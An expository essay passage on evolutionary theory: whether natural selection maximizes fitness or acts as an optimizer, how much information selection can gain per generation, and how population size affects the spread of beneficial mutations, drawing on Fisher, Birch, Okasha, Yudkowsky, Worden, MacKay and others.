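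A population of cooperators has a mean fitness of 3. If a few defectors appear, they mostly meet cooperators and leave nearly five offspring each, so they spread. As they spread, they meet each other more often and their advantage brings in less. But a defector always does better than a cooperator would against the same partner, because five is more than three and one is more than zero. If $q$ is the share of defectors, the mean fitness is $3 - q - q^2$, which falls with every increase in $q$. Starting with 1% defectors, selection produces the following:

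| Generation | Defectors | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 |
| 5 | 12% | 2.64 | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| 8 | 42% | 1.74 | 3.32 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 75% | 0.76 | 2.02 | 1.70 |
| 13 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

A population that was tripling every generation ends up barely replacing itself. After the first defectors appeared, selection favoured the fitter type in every generation, and this lowered mean fitness from 3 to 1 without any accident or further harmful mutation.

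Fisher's theorem still holds here. In generation 8 the variance in offspring number between the two types is 0.608, and dividing it by the mean of 2.40 gives a predicted rise of 0.25. In generation 9 defectors make up 58% of the population. If each type still left as many offspring as before, the mean would rise by 0.25, to 2.66. But because there are now more defectors to meet, cooperators leave only 1.26 offspring and defectors 2.68, so the mean actually falls by 0.32, to 2.08.

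In 1972, the population geneticist George Price interpreted Fisher's theorem as giving only part of the change in mean fitness, the part we would see if the average effects of genes stayed the same. This interpretation explains how Fisher could believe his theorem while constructing an example in which mean fitness falls.

Some biologists attribute Fisher's part of the change to natural selection and the rest to a changing environment. They can then say that selection always raises fitness, even when the changing environment lowers it by more. Birch rejects this, and the example supports him. Cooperators do worse in generation 9 because selection has produced more defectors. The philosopher Samir Okasha had suggested reading the theorem as describing selection in a constant environment, where "environment" includes the mix of genes in the population. Birch replies that selection can't act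 while that mix stays constant, because selection changes it.

The decline depends on random meetings. If more than half of a rare defector's meetings were with other defectors, as might happen if offspring stayed near their parents, it would average fewer than three offspring, while cooperators would still average three. In both cases selection favours whichever type leaves more offspring, but the results are very different.

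### Moran, Birch and the missing peak

Mean fitness can fall even if no organism's fitness depends on the others, because sexual reproduction breaks up good combinations of genes. Suppose organisms carry one copy of each of two genes. The combinations *AB* and *ab* have a fitness of 1, while *Ab* and *aB* have a fitness of 0.5. Half the population is *AB* and half is *ab*, so the mean is 1. If they mate at random, half of all matings are between the two types, and free recombination gives half the offspring of those matings a mixed combination. A quarter of the next generation is therefore mixed, and the mean falls to 0.875. Recombination causes this fall, so someone could still say that selection tends to raise mean fitness and will remove the mixed types later.

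In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran showed that selection doesn't always make up the loss, using a two-gene model in which mean fitness decreases over time and the population comes to rest far from any peak. He took this to refute the whole picture of selection as a climb up a landscape. The picture does hold in models with a single gene, random mating, differences only in survival, and fitnesses that don't depend on how common each type is. According to Birch, it no longer holds if any of these assumptions is relaxed. Selection favours a gene if its present carriers do well on average, whatever combinations their offspring will inherit.

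A population can even settle at a low point in fitness. Suppose most of the seeds on an island are medium-sized, so selection moves the birds towards medium beaks. Once they all have medium beaks, they compete for the same seeds, and a bird with a slightly larger or smaller beak would do better. Selection has brought the population to a fitness minimum, where it may split in two. Birch cites work on such "branching points" as evidence that fitness minima can play an important role in evolution.

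In *Fitness Maximization*, Birch (2017) distinguishes four claims that people often conflate, and argues that none of them entails any of the others. Two are about a population's mean fitness: that it is as high as possible at every evolutionary equilibrium, and that selection reliably raises it. The other two are about individuals: that a population is at equilibrium only when every organism has the best form available to it, and that selection reliably moves the population towards that state.

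The difference matters in the population of defectors, where mean fitness is the lowest possible even though each defector is doing the best it can, because a lone cooperator would leave no offspring. But the claims about individuals have exceptions too. A person with one copy of the sickle-cell gene variant has some protection against malaria, but a person with two copies has a serious blood disease. Where malaria is common, selection keeps both versions of the gene in the population, so some children are still born with the disease and others without the protection.

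The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared such a population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. If a new mutation protected against malaria without causing the disease, the population would leave its temporary stop. He argued that at the final stop every organism would be doing the best it could, given what the others do. Whether real populations get that far depends on how often suitable mutations arise and how long the environment stays the same, and we can't learn either from a theorem.

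### Organisms as agents, and selection as an agent

Biologists often talk about goals, usually without confusion. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha distinguished two ways they do this. One is to treat an evolved organism as an agent, as when a biologist says that a cactus grows spines to protect itself from animals. The other is to treat natural selection itself as an agent, as Dennett did when he asked what Mother Nature had in mind. Okasha thought that the first is often justified and the second often leads to confusion.

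According to Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, part of Okasha's reason is that an agent needs "unity of purpose". An organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its own fitness. A cactus more or less meets this condition, since its spines, roots and flowers all help it survive and reproduce. Plants with male-sterility genes meet it less well. Selection across cheetahs and gazelles doesn't meet it at all.

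Okasha also reviewed the theorems that might have shown that selection has a goal of its own, including Fisher's, and concluded that no general theory shows that selection maximizes fitness. Biologists therefore have to study a trait to show that it is well adapted, and can't infer this just because selection produced it. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) writes that Darwinism requires us to deny that evolution is goal-directed but allows us to say that organisms are.

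Wilson doubts that unity of purpose separates agents from non-agents so sharply. People have conflicting desires and are still agents, so unity is a matter of degree. A single population with few internal conflicts could therefore count as somewhat agent-like, but this gives little support for treating selection as a whole as an agent. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, sides with Okasha and thinks that treating selection as an agent has too often misled people, though he notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended the practice.

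Dennett complained that critics of such talk seldom give examples of the harm it does. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, considers this a fair challenge. The population of cooperators is a reasonable example. Someone who thought of selection as an agent that wants fit populations would expect it to preserve the mean of 3, and would be wrong in every generation.

### Grafen's maximizing agents

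The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to prove that selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximizing their fitness. He borrowed his method from economics, treating an organism as if it "chooses" from a set of possible forms or behaviours. The best choice gives the highest value of some quantity, such as expected offspring relative to the population's average. Grafen proved several links between this kind of choice and changes in gene frequencies. For example, if every organism has made the best choice, there are no differences in fitness for selection to act on, and no available alternative that selection would favour. If organisms differ in fitness, genes associated with higher fitness become more common.

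The proofs assume that there is no mutation and that every organism faces the same problem. Grafen's first version also excluded social behaviour. He later allowed for it by replacing an organism's own reproduction with its inclusive fitness, which also counts its effects on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness. He still assumed that an organism's fitness doesn't depend on how common its type is. Others have suggested treating the make-up of the population as part of the environment, but then the best choice can change every generation, as it might for the birds with medium beaks.

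Birch accepts the proofs but doesn't think they show what selection will do. Suppose organisms carry two copies of a gene, and all of them have the best combination, *AB*. After one round of random mating, a quarter of the offspring are *AA* and a quarter are *BB*, so the population has moved away from the optimum. Grafen discussed such cases and admitted that they may call the value of his links into question. The links also hold in a population that cycles among gene variants, as in Yudkowsky's example, so they don't show that improvements accumulate.

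Gardner (2019), who has worked with Grafen, defends the idea of agents mainly on practical grounds. People who struggle with a logical problem often solve it easily when someone restates it in terms of agents with goals, so biologists who think this way are more likely to notice interesting patterns. That is a good reason to treat organisms as agents, and Grafen's proofs may help to explain why doing so often works. But the agent in his proofs is always the organism, so even if they established everything he hoped for, they would not show that selection itself has goals.

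### Direction without a represented goal

A better reply is that an optimizer doesn't need to represent its goal. In 2020, the AI researcher Alex Flint defined optimizing systems only by what they do. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target states from any of a much larger set of starting states, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball rolling into a valley qualifies, because it ends up at the bottom from many starting points and returns if someone nudges it.

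Fisher's sex ratio meets this definition well. Whether a population starts with too many males or too many females, selection moves it back towards equal numbers, and would do so again after a disease that killed mostly males. A population that includes some defectors also meets the definition, because it moves towards all defectors, and if an experimenter replaced half of them with cooperators, the cooperators would disappear again. On Flint's definition, this population is an optimizing system whose target is the state with the lowest possible mean fitness, so selection can be an optimizer without optimizing fitness.

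However, Flint's definition is broad enough to include the ball in the valley. Okasha recounts that the philosopher Ernest Nagel had earlier described goal-directed systems in a similar way, as systems that can reach the same end by different routes and compensate for disturbances. But Nagel added a requirement to exclude a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Meeting Flint's definition therefore shows that a system has a direction, but does not come close to showing that it is intelligent. A population that cycles forever may not meet even this definition, unless an observer makes the target broad enough to include the whole cycle.

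Yudkowsky conceded in 2008 that neither evolution nor humans have consistent utility functions. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. He therefore regarded "optimization process" as an approximation in both cases. This is a good answer to anyone who would disqualify selection merely for being inconsistent, since people are inconsistent too. But it doesn't address the objection that selection lacks a represented goal, because people do represent what they want, however inconsistently.

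### What depends on having a goal

Whether this view rules out intelligence depends on the kind of goal selection is said to lack. If selection lacks a represented goal, it fails any definition that requires planning, as well as Drever's, which requires some awareness of an objective. It could still meet Legg and Hutter's definition, which counts only the rewards an agent collects. But if an observer chose mean fitness as the reward, the defectors would score very poorly.

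If a population lacks even a consistent direction, Yudkowsky's definition fails as well, because there is no ranking by which to score the population's optimization. Kurzweil's definition also fails, because it requires resources to serve goals. Dearborn's definition in terms of learning is less vulnerable to this objection, since a population can retain information about its surroundings without moving toward a fixed target, but his phrase "profit by experience" still requires some standard for what counts as profit.

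Experiments can show whether a population has a direction, though they cannot decide whether intelligence requires a represented goal. A biologist could start several populations from different mixtures of types, predict where they will end up, and disturb them on the way. If they still reach the predicted state, they have a direction in Flint's sense. The usual test of whether fitness has improved, in which descendants compete against their ancestors, would misrepresent the defectors. Placed among the original cooperators, they would leave five offspring to the cooperators' three, and would look like an improvement. The experimenter would also have to grow each type alone to discover that the cooperators triple while the defectors only replace themselves.

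Nobody knows how often selection in nature resembles this case. Bourrat points out that in many cases a type's fitness depends on how common it is, but that well-adapted organisms are also widespread. Birch suggests working backwards from particular traits. If a trait is close to the best available, biologists can ask which mating patterns, mutation rates and social conditions would have allowed selection to produce it, and then look for evidence that those conditions held among the species' ancestors.

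## How much information selection gains per generation

When selection has a steady direction in a population, biologists often measure its speed in bits per generation, treating selection as a process that carries information from an environment into a gene pool. For decades, a common estimate was about one bit per generation for a whole species, which would make selection an extremely slow way to gain information. That estimate is reasonable for populations without recombination, but sexual populations can gain information much faster. Even then, selection extracts only a small fraction of a bit from each organism.

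### The cost of selection

In 1957, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how many deaths natural selection requires to replace one gene variant in a population with a better one. According to *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, he started from the difficulty breeders have in selecting for many qualities at once. A farmer who culls half the herd for poor milk can't cull many more for bad legs and still have enough cows.

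Haldane counted "selective deaths", in which an organism dies or fails to breed because it carries the worse variant. His surprising result, according to de Vladar and Barton (2011), in *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, was that the number of these deaths doesn't depend on how strong selection is. Suppose that one organism in 1,024 carries the better variant and that all carriers survive. If everyone else dies at once, the population shrinks to 1/1,024 of its size, which is ten halvings. If only half of the others die in each generation, the survivors can replace the losses, but the deaths still add up to ten halvings by the time practically everyone is a carrier. If 1% of the others die in each generation, the process takes hundreds of generations, but the total is the same because the carriers' share grows by exactly the factor by which the deaths shrink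 the population, and it has to grow 1,024-fold.

Motoo Kimura, another geneticist, saw that this cost is also an amount of information. A randomly chosen organism has one chance in 1,024 of carrying the gene at the start and is certain to carry it at the end, so the gene pool has gained ten bits. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura (1961) estimated a species' typical cost, which works out to about 0.29 bits per generation. He thought the ancestors of higher animals might have accumulated about $10^8$ bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian.

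A species can sustain the deaths selection requires only if it produces surplus offspring. If two parents have 16 offspring and two survive to breed, one in eight survives, and selection supplies at most three bits. With four offspring, the limit is one bit. The true gain should be lower, because many deaths are accidents unrelated to genes.

### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

Yudkowsky used this argument in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). He put the limit for mammals at roughly one bit per generation for the whole gene pool, so a variant that adds 50% to an organism's offspring and one that adds 1% would have to compete for the same bit.

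Yudkowsky then tried to calculate how much information a genome could hold. Copying errors keep damaging it, and selection has to remove the damage. A very harmful mutation kills its first carrier, while a mildly harmful one may spread to thousands before it kills anyone, but on average it takes one death to remove each mutation. Mammals make about one error per hundred million DNA bases copied. He concluded that one bit of selection could maintain only about a hundred million meaningful bases. At two bits per base, that is 25 megabytes, and the rest of the human genome's three billion bases would have to be junk.

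Yudkowsky also checked the argument with a program in which each pair of parents had four children and the fitter half of the population survived. The results did not match the argument. Wei Dai, who took part in the discussion, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information a population could maintain rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky added a warning to the post and asked readers not to cite his calculation. He still thought that about one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution.

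In *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, Yudkowsky later traced the error to the step from mutations to deaths. Even if each mutation leads to one death on average, a single death can remove many mutations, because the organisms that die tend to carry more of them. Suppose that all three billion bases mattered, so that each copy of the genome picked up 30 harmful mutations per generation. If organisms carried about 1,400 such mutations on average, the number would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 37. The half with the fewest mutations would then carry about 30 fewer than average, so removing the other half would offset the 30 new ones. This requires random mating, recombination that restores the variation each generation, and selection that always removes the organisms with the most mutations. The example shows that Yudkowsky's limit doesn't follow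 from his premises, but not that the whole genome is meaningful.

The chemists Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed another limit, a mutation rate above which a population loses all its genetic information in an "error catastrophe". In *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?*, Altenberg (2019) calls this an artefact of assuming that one genome is fit and all others are equally unfit, as in the 20-site landscape where only the all-ones genome has an advantage. If each site multiplies fitness separately, the information declines gradually as the mutation rate rises, and there is no maximum genome length. But his model assumes an infinite population. With 10,000 sites, a 1% mutation rate and a halving of fitness for each bad site, his formulas give about 8,600 bits, but the average organism is less than $10^{-40}$ times as fit as the best, and no real species has enough offspring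 to survive that.

### Worden against MacKay

The physicist Robert Worden had published a more general speed limit in 1995, which he restated in a postscript. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) measures information in an organism's observable traits. If half of a species has blue eyes and half brown, and selection makes all eyes blue, the species gains one bit. If selection also halves the spread of body weights, the species gains another bit. With $N$ offspring per pair, the limit is about $\log_2(N/2)$ bits per generation, and Worden argued that sexual reproduction does not raise it. He conceded that his mathematics was not rigorous.

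David MacKay, a physicist who worked on information theory, reached a very different result in a 1999 paper and a 2003 textbook. In his model, each genome has $G$ sites, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Each generation, the population doubles and the less fit half dies. The population gains up to about one bit per generation with mutation alone, but can gain on the order of $\sqrt{G}$ bits per generation with recombination.

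If each genome in a population has 10,000 sites set at random, the average genome has 5,000 good sites, with a standard deviation of 50, and the better half averages about 5,040. If offspring copied one parent, the next generation would be less varied, and soon nearly everyone would descend from the best few genomes and further gains would have to wait for new mutations. Recombination reshuffles the good sites, so some children get more of them than either parent had, and selection again has a wide range of genomes to act on. In a large population where each site is inherited independently, the average then rises by about 31 good sites per generation in later generations.

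Worden objected that counting good sites isn't a proper measure of information, since only a privileged observer knows which sites are good. A good site is indeed not the same as a bit. After ten generations the average genome has about 320 more good sites, so each site is good about 53% of the time instead of 50%. That is only 0.003 bits per site, or 30 bits in all, but the old limit would allow no more than ten bits from ten rounds of killing half the population. After about 250 generations nearly every site is good, which is 10,000 bits, or an average of 40 per generation. MacKay's conclusion therefore holds under a stricter measure, if his model of fitness is sound.

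### Does fitness add up?

Worden's main objection was that fitness is not additive in this way. A protein works only if it folds correctly, and its folding is not a sum of separate contributions from its parts. A chain of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme fails. An eye or a brain needs many parts that fit together. In such cases, he wrote, fitness is more like a product, which is zero if any term is zero.

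MacKay's argument would still hold if the effects of good sites multiplied instead of adding. If each good site raised fitness by 1%, the organism with the most good sites would still be the fittest, and the same half of the population would die. The argument runs into a problem when a change that is good in one genome is bad in another. Geneticists call this dependence between sites epistasis, and it is very common.

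*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) gives the most extreme case. It compares two versions of a standard model in which a population starts with a random genome and gains beneficial mutations one at a time until no single mutation would raise its fitness. Without epistasis, the population always reaches the best genome, which requires changing about 75% of its sites. If each site's effect on fitness depends on every other site, a population with five million sites stops after only about 17 improvements. Any further single change would reduce fitness, so selection now protects every site. Counting two bits for each protected site would give ten million bits, although nearly all of the genome would still be the random starting sequence.

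Real organisms lie between these extremes. MacKay claimed only that many small changes are available at any time and that their effects combine roughly linearly. These assumptions make the additive model a poor guide to how a new protein arises, but a reasonable one for fine adjustments to organisms that already work. Cohen's *Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations* reports that the model has been useful for analysing viruses and bacteria in the laboratory. In its simulations of the model, recombination also sped up adaptation dramatically at intermediate population sizes.

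Worden also considered a hypothetical new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. Chance would almost never produce all of it at once, so it evolves in ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread through half the population, so the whole organ takes about 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation. He could think of no way for sex to speed this up.

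One way is for the stages to overlap. If each four-bit part is useful without the others, all ten can spread at once in different lineages, and recombination can bring them together. By Worden's accounting, this would take about 130 generations rather than 1,300. A hundred such parts would yield about three bits per generation, which is above his limit for a species with four offspring per pair. If each part is useless until the previous one is in place, his figure of 1,300 generations still applies.

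If each of a hundred parts increases an organism's number of offspring by 2%, an organism with all of them would have seven times as many offspring as one with none. A slow-breeding mammal probably couldn't produce that many, but it doesn't have to, because no organism has all hundred parts yet. When each part is present in half the population, nearly every organism has between 35 and 65 of them, and the fittest leave perhaps 1.4 times as many offspring as the average. MacKay had criticised Worden for treating an organism's chances of breeding as fixed by its genes, instead of relative to its competitors. Worden called this a red herring, but the distinction determines whether a population must produce enough offspring to allow for competition against an ideal organism that doesn't exist.

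### Information as a departure from neutrality

The most general account so far is by Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They compare what happens under selection with what would happen without it, much like the control population with randomly chosen parents that could supply a baseline for optimization power. Imagine running evolution many times from the same start, with and without selection, and recording how often each outcome occurs. The information that selection has accumulated is

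$$D = \sum_u \psi(u)\,\log_2 \frac{\psi(u)}{\varphi(u)}$$

Here $u$ is an outcome, $\psi(u)$ is its probability with selection, and $\varphi(u)$ is its probability under neutrality, where mutation, drift and other forces act without selection. If selection makes no difference, $D$ is zero. If selection fixes one particular DNA base where all four would otherwise have been equally likely, $D$ is two bits. $D$ also avoids a flaw in Worden's measure. A population with mixed eye colours can become entirely blue-eyed by luck, and under his measure this would count as a gain of one bit. $D$ is zero in this case because neutral populations become entirely blue-eyed equally often.

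An outcome can be the state of a whole population, the genome of one member or a trait of that member. The information in the population is always at least as great as the information in the genome, which is at least as great as the information in the trait. A limit on the first is therefore a limit on all three over the whole process, if it starts with no information. The limit for one generation is

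$$\Delta D \leq k N \langle C \rangle, \qquad C = \sum_g x_g \hat{w}_g \log_2 \hat{w}_g$$

$N$ is the population size, and $k$ is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents of each offspring. $C$ is the cost of selection, and the angle brackets mean its average over possible populations. In the formula for $C$, $x_g$ is the share of genotype $g$, and $\hat{w}_g$ is its fitness divided by the population's average fitness.

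The limit on how much information selection can gain per generation depends on how much fitness varies. If all individuals are equally fit, the limit is zero. When selection is weak, it is about 0.72 times the variance in relative fitness, so doubling the standard deviation roughly quadruples the limit. This variance can't grow indefinitely, because no organism can have fewer than zero offspring or more than its body can produce. In his thesis, *Genetic information and biological optimization*, Hledík (2024) names population size and fitness variance as the two key quantities.

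In the population used earlier to illustrate Bayes' theorem, one round of selection raises the fitter type's share from 10% to 14.3%, a change of 0.013 bits. If the population has 10,000 asexual organisms, the limit for the next generation is 132 bits, and selection reaches this limit at the level of the population. The type should grow from 1,000 members to about 1,430, whereas luck alone would usually change its number by only about 30. The odds against luck producing such a large increase are about $2^{132}$ to one. Observing a single organism provides only 0.013 bits of information about what selection has done.

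Population size can also affect how much information ends up in the genomes. Suppose that a new variant appears in one member of a population of 100. By luck alone, it has a 1% chance of reaching fixation, meaning that every member has it. To make fixation certain, selection would have to let only the carrier breed. This gains 6.6 bits at a cost of 6.6, or one bit per unit of cost, as the older theories said. Weak selection that doubles the variant's chance to 2% gains under 0.006 bits, but the rate can be as high as 100 bits per unit of cost, one for every member of the population. About 1,200 such variants would together gain 6.6 bits, at a cost that could be as low as 0.07.

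Strong selection is less efficient because much of it goes into speeding the variant along a path that can't be recovered from the final genome. Kimura's and Worden's models left out drift, so they didn't capture the more efficient gains that are possible when selection only slightly shifts the odds that a variant will spread.

Hledík and colleagues also simulated a population of 40 organisms with 1,000 sites, mutation and free recombination. Each good site multiplied fitness by 1.01, too little to keep any one site reliably good. But together the sites maintained 88 bits of information about the trait under selection, with a variance in relative fitness of only 0.0017. The researchers point out that many human traits depend on large numbers of genetic differences with small effects, the arrangement in which selection is most efficient.

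For a population of 10,000 with two selected parents per offspring, a cost of 0.03 would permit 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, since some selection was surely strong and changing environments would have reversed part of the gain. Linked genes and epistasis can also interfere. The result removes the theoretical ceiling of one bit per generation, but it does not measure how fast any species has gained information.

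### Bits per organism

The higher limit matters less if one counts organisms rather than generations. Dividing it by the population size removes $N$ and leaves $kC$, or 0.06 bits per organism in the human example. Yudkowsky's estimate of one bit for the whole gene pool would have meant 0.0001 bits per organism in the same population. The criticism that selection must waste almost all the information available from births and deaths was therefore too strong, by a factor of up to 600. But a maximum of 0.06 bits is still very little to get from a whole lifetime. By comparison, the solver who knew that the 20 sites were independent got nearly a full bit from each try.

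*Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm* (Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues, 2022) made a more direct comparison. It simulated a population of two types, one twice as fit as the other. At each step, one organism reproduced, with the fitter type more likely to be chosen, and the offspring replaced another organism picked at random. As in the Bayesian parallel, each type's share of the population represented confidence that it was the fitter one. The paper compared this process with a learner that observed births and deaths under the same rules and updated its beliefs by Bayes' theorem. Before each step, the learner reset the population to the mixture that would make the next birth and death most informative. It identified the fitter type several times faster than the evolving population did, though its confidence fluctuated more.

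Selection gains less information than an experimenter could because its steps become less informative as the fitter type spreads. When the types are equally common, about half of all steps change the mixture. Once the fitter type makes up 90%, only about one step in seven does, because most births and deaths replace one member of that type with another. An experimenter would go back to an even mixture, but a population can't do so without giving up the advantage it has gained.

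The comparison was somewhat unfair to selection. The learner knew in advance that there were only two possible environments, and it could rearrange the population without penalty. Its only task was to find out which type was better, while selection was also filling the population with fitter organisms. Still, the result shows that an observer can gain considerably more information from the same kind of births and deaths than selection does. This supports Yudkowsky's charge that selection is inefficient, and it doesn't depend on a limit of one bit per generation.

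### Where the bits come from

The information that selection gains is usually said to come from the environment. Frank (2009), in *Natural Selection Maximizes Fisher Information*, describes information as flowing from the environment to the genome by natural selection. Peck and Waxman give the example of a cactus: someone who sees one can guess that its surroundings are dry. In a desert, organisms that lose too much water die, so the genes of the survivors come to reflect the dry conditions.

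William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, and the engineer Robert Marks argued in *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009) that a successful search needs prior information about the problem. Their example is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from zero to nine. Someone who tries eight of the 100,000 combinations has a chance of 8 in 100,000, which corresponds to a difficulty of 13.6 bits. If she knows that all the digits are even, only 3,125 combinations remain and the difficulty falls to 8.6 bits. They call the difference of five bits "active information". In general, it is $\log_2(q/p)$, where $p$ is the chance that a blind search succeeds and $q$ is the chance that the informed search does.

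Dembski and Marks relied on the no-free-lunch theorem. It states that all search methods that never test the same genome twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning fitness values to genomes. To see why, suppose the fitness values in the 20-site landscape were shuffled at random among its million or so genomes. Finding a genome with 19 ones would then give no clue to where the best genome is. On the original landscape, the parent-and-child method has roughly an even chance of success within 130 tries, while a blind sampler has about one chance in 8,000. The difference is about 12 bits of active information, which comes from the landscape's slope. Dembski and Marks hold that such information must come from somewhere, and that in a computer search it comes from the programmer.

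Dembski and Marks's mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that anyone had to supply the slope that selection climbs in nature. The mathematician Olle Häggström, and later the biologist Joe Felsenstein and the computer scientist Tom English, replied that ordinary physics makes fitness landscapes smooth enough for selection to climb. English's criticism was especially awkward for Dembski and Marks, because they cite his theorem about the limits of search in support of their own.

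In a shuffled landscape, changing one DNA base would be as drastic as replacing the whole genome with a random one. At the error rate Yudkowsky used, a human child inherits about 60 new mutations, so in such a landscape it would be no more likely to live than a random string of DNA. In reality, most children live. Many mutations have no effect, and others alter a protein slightly or change how much of it a cell makes. Things that are far apart or chemically unrelated usually have little influence on each other, so a change in eye pigment doesn't normally stop the liver from working. The average over all possible landscapes is therefore a poor guide to those on which organisms evolve.

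Active information can also arise without anyone putting in knowledge beforehand. Dembski and Marks include the benefit of making more tries. Someone who can hear a lock's tumblers gains more, which they count as information about the structure of the search. Selection on a fitness slope is similar, because differences in survival show which changes help before the population reaches the best genome.

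This reply doesn't guarantee that every landscape is smooth enough. Peck and Waxman's extreme case, where progress ends after 17 steps, is as mathematically valid as the additive one, and only experiments can show which of them a given organ or protein resembles. Human engineers rely on similar regularities. They can improve a bridge by adjusting it only because a slightly thicker beam usually makes a slightly stronger bridge, and nobody thinks them less intelligent because they didn't create that regularity themselves.

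## What population size and time change

To change a population, a useful mutation must arise, avoid being lost by chance while it is still rare, and then spread. Population genetics has simple formulas for how likely a new variant is to spread and how long that takes. Together with the mutation rate, they show that useful mutations arise much sooner in a larger population but don't spread any faster.

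### How a new variant spreads

Yudkowsky used both formulas to calculate how slow selection is in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Suppose carriers of a variant have $1+s$ times as many offspring as everyone else. In a population of $N$ organisms, the number of generations it takes to go from one copy to fixation is about

$$T \approx \frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

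With a 3% advantage ($s = 0.03$), fixation takes about 768 generations in a population of 100,000 and about 875 in a population of 500,000.

The formula follows from compound growth. Each generation multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1.03. In the population of 100,000, that ratio has to rise from about one to 100,000 to about 100,000 to one, a ten-billion-fold increase. The natural logarithm of ten billion is 23.03, and dividing it by 0.03 gives 768. The variant takes half of this time to reach half the population and the other half to replace the remaining non-carriers. Because the time depends on the logarithm of $N$, fixation takes only twice as long in a population of 10 billion as in one of 100,000. It takes much longer when the advantage is smaller. At 1%, fixation in a population of a million takes 2,763 generations, or about 69,000 years for a species with 25-year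 generations.

Most useful variants disappear before they spread through the whole population. The first carrier may die young or leave no offspring, however good its genes are. A single new copy with advantage $s$ has about a $2s$ chance of eventually spreading to everyone, which is about 6% for a variant with a 3% advantage.

To see where the 2 comes from, let $p$ be the chance that one carrier's line survives. The line dies out only if the lines of all the carrier's offspring do. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution with mean $1+s$, then $1-p = e^{-(1+s)p}$. For small $s$, the solution is close to $2s$. When $s$ is 3%, the equation gives 5.8%, but when $s$ is 50%, it gives 58%, compared with 100% from $2s$. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* simulated 200,000 new variants at each of many values of $s$ in a population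 of 250,000. The results followed the $2s$ line for small $s$ and fell increasingly below it as $s$ grew.

Both formulas assume a large population of constant size, a small and constant advantage, and no other useful mutations spreading at the same time. The $2s$ rule also assumes that chance causes only moderate variation in the number of offspring. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives the chance more generally as $2s/\rho^2$, where $\rho^2$ is the variance in the number of offspring. This variance is about 1 in the standard model. In a species where a few lucky parents produce most of the young, it might be 10, and the chance would fall from 6% to 0.6%. The time formula assumes steady growth from the first copy, but variants that survive have usually had a lucky start, so they tend to spread somewhat faster than the formula predicts.

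### What a larger population buys

Population size doesn't appear in $2s$, but it determines how often a mutation arises. Suppose each organism has one copy of the genome and a particular mutation occurs once in 100 million births. A population of a million will produce it about once in 100 generations, while a population of 10 billion will produce it about 100 times per generation. If the mutation has a 3% advantage, about 17 copies must arise, on average, before one spreads.

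| Population | New copies per generation | Average wait for a copy that will spread | Generations to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 167,000 generations | 610 |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 1,700 generations | 920 |
| 100 million | 1 | 17 generations | 1,230 |
| 10 billion | 100 | less than one generation | 1,540 |

Waiting for the mutation takes nearly all the time in the smallest population, while the variant's spread takes nearly all of it in the largest. The last figure in the table is somewhat too high, because many copies spread at once in the largest population. Beyond about 100 million organisms, extra size does little to speed up this one mutation.

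A larger population still shortens the wait for rarer events. Two particular mutations will arise together in the same birth about once in $10^{16}$ births, which is once in a million generations for a population of 10 billion and once in 10 billion generations for a population of a million.

A larger population also lets selection act on smaller advantages. In a population of 100, a new variant has a 1% chance of fixation by luck alone, and an advantage of 0.1% barely raises that chance. In a population of a million, the same advantage raises the chance from one in a million to about one in 500.

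Yudkowsky argued that adaptations with several parts take especially long to evolve, because each part has to spread before the next becomes useful. In his example, variant *B* gives an advantage of 5%, but only to organisms that also have *A*. While only 1% of the population has *A*, the average advantage of *B* is 0.05%, so a new copy of *B* has a 0.1% chance of spreading. Once everyone has *A*, the chance is 10%. He concluded that *A* must first spread over a thousand generations, then *B* over another thousand, and so on.

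That conclusion is reasonable for small populations, but weaker for very large ones. In an asexual population of 10 billion, 100 million organisms have *A* when it has spread to just 1% of the population. At the mutation rate used above, *B* will arise in one of them about once per generation, and that organism's offspring will inherit both. *B* can therefore start to spread long before *A* has finished spreading.

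### Competing improvements

In large asexual populations, lineages with different beneficial mutations compete with each other, an effect called clonal interference that the formulas leave out. Suppose one lineage has a mutation that gives a 3% advantage and another has a different mutation that gives a 5% advantage. Both outgrow the original type, but the second also outgrows the first and eventually replaces it. The 3% mutation is lost even though it survived the dangerous early generations, and the population can have both improvements only if the lost mutation arises again in the winning lineage.

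A population ten times larger produces ten times as many useful mutations, but it does not adapt ten times as fast, because more of those mutations are lost in competition with one another. The lineages that win do tend to have larger advantages, because there are more mutations to select from. This competition slows sexual populations less, because recombination can put competing mutations into one genome.

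### Lenski's flasks

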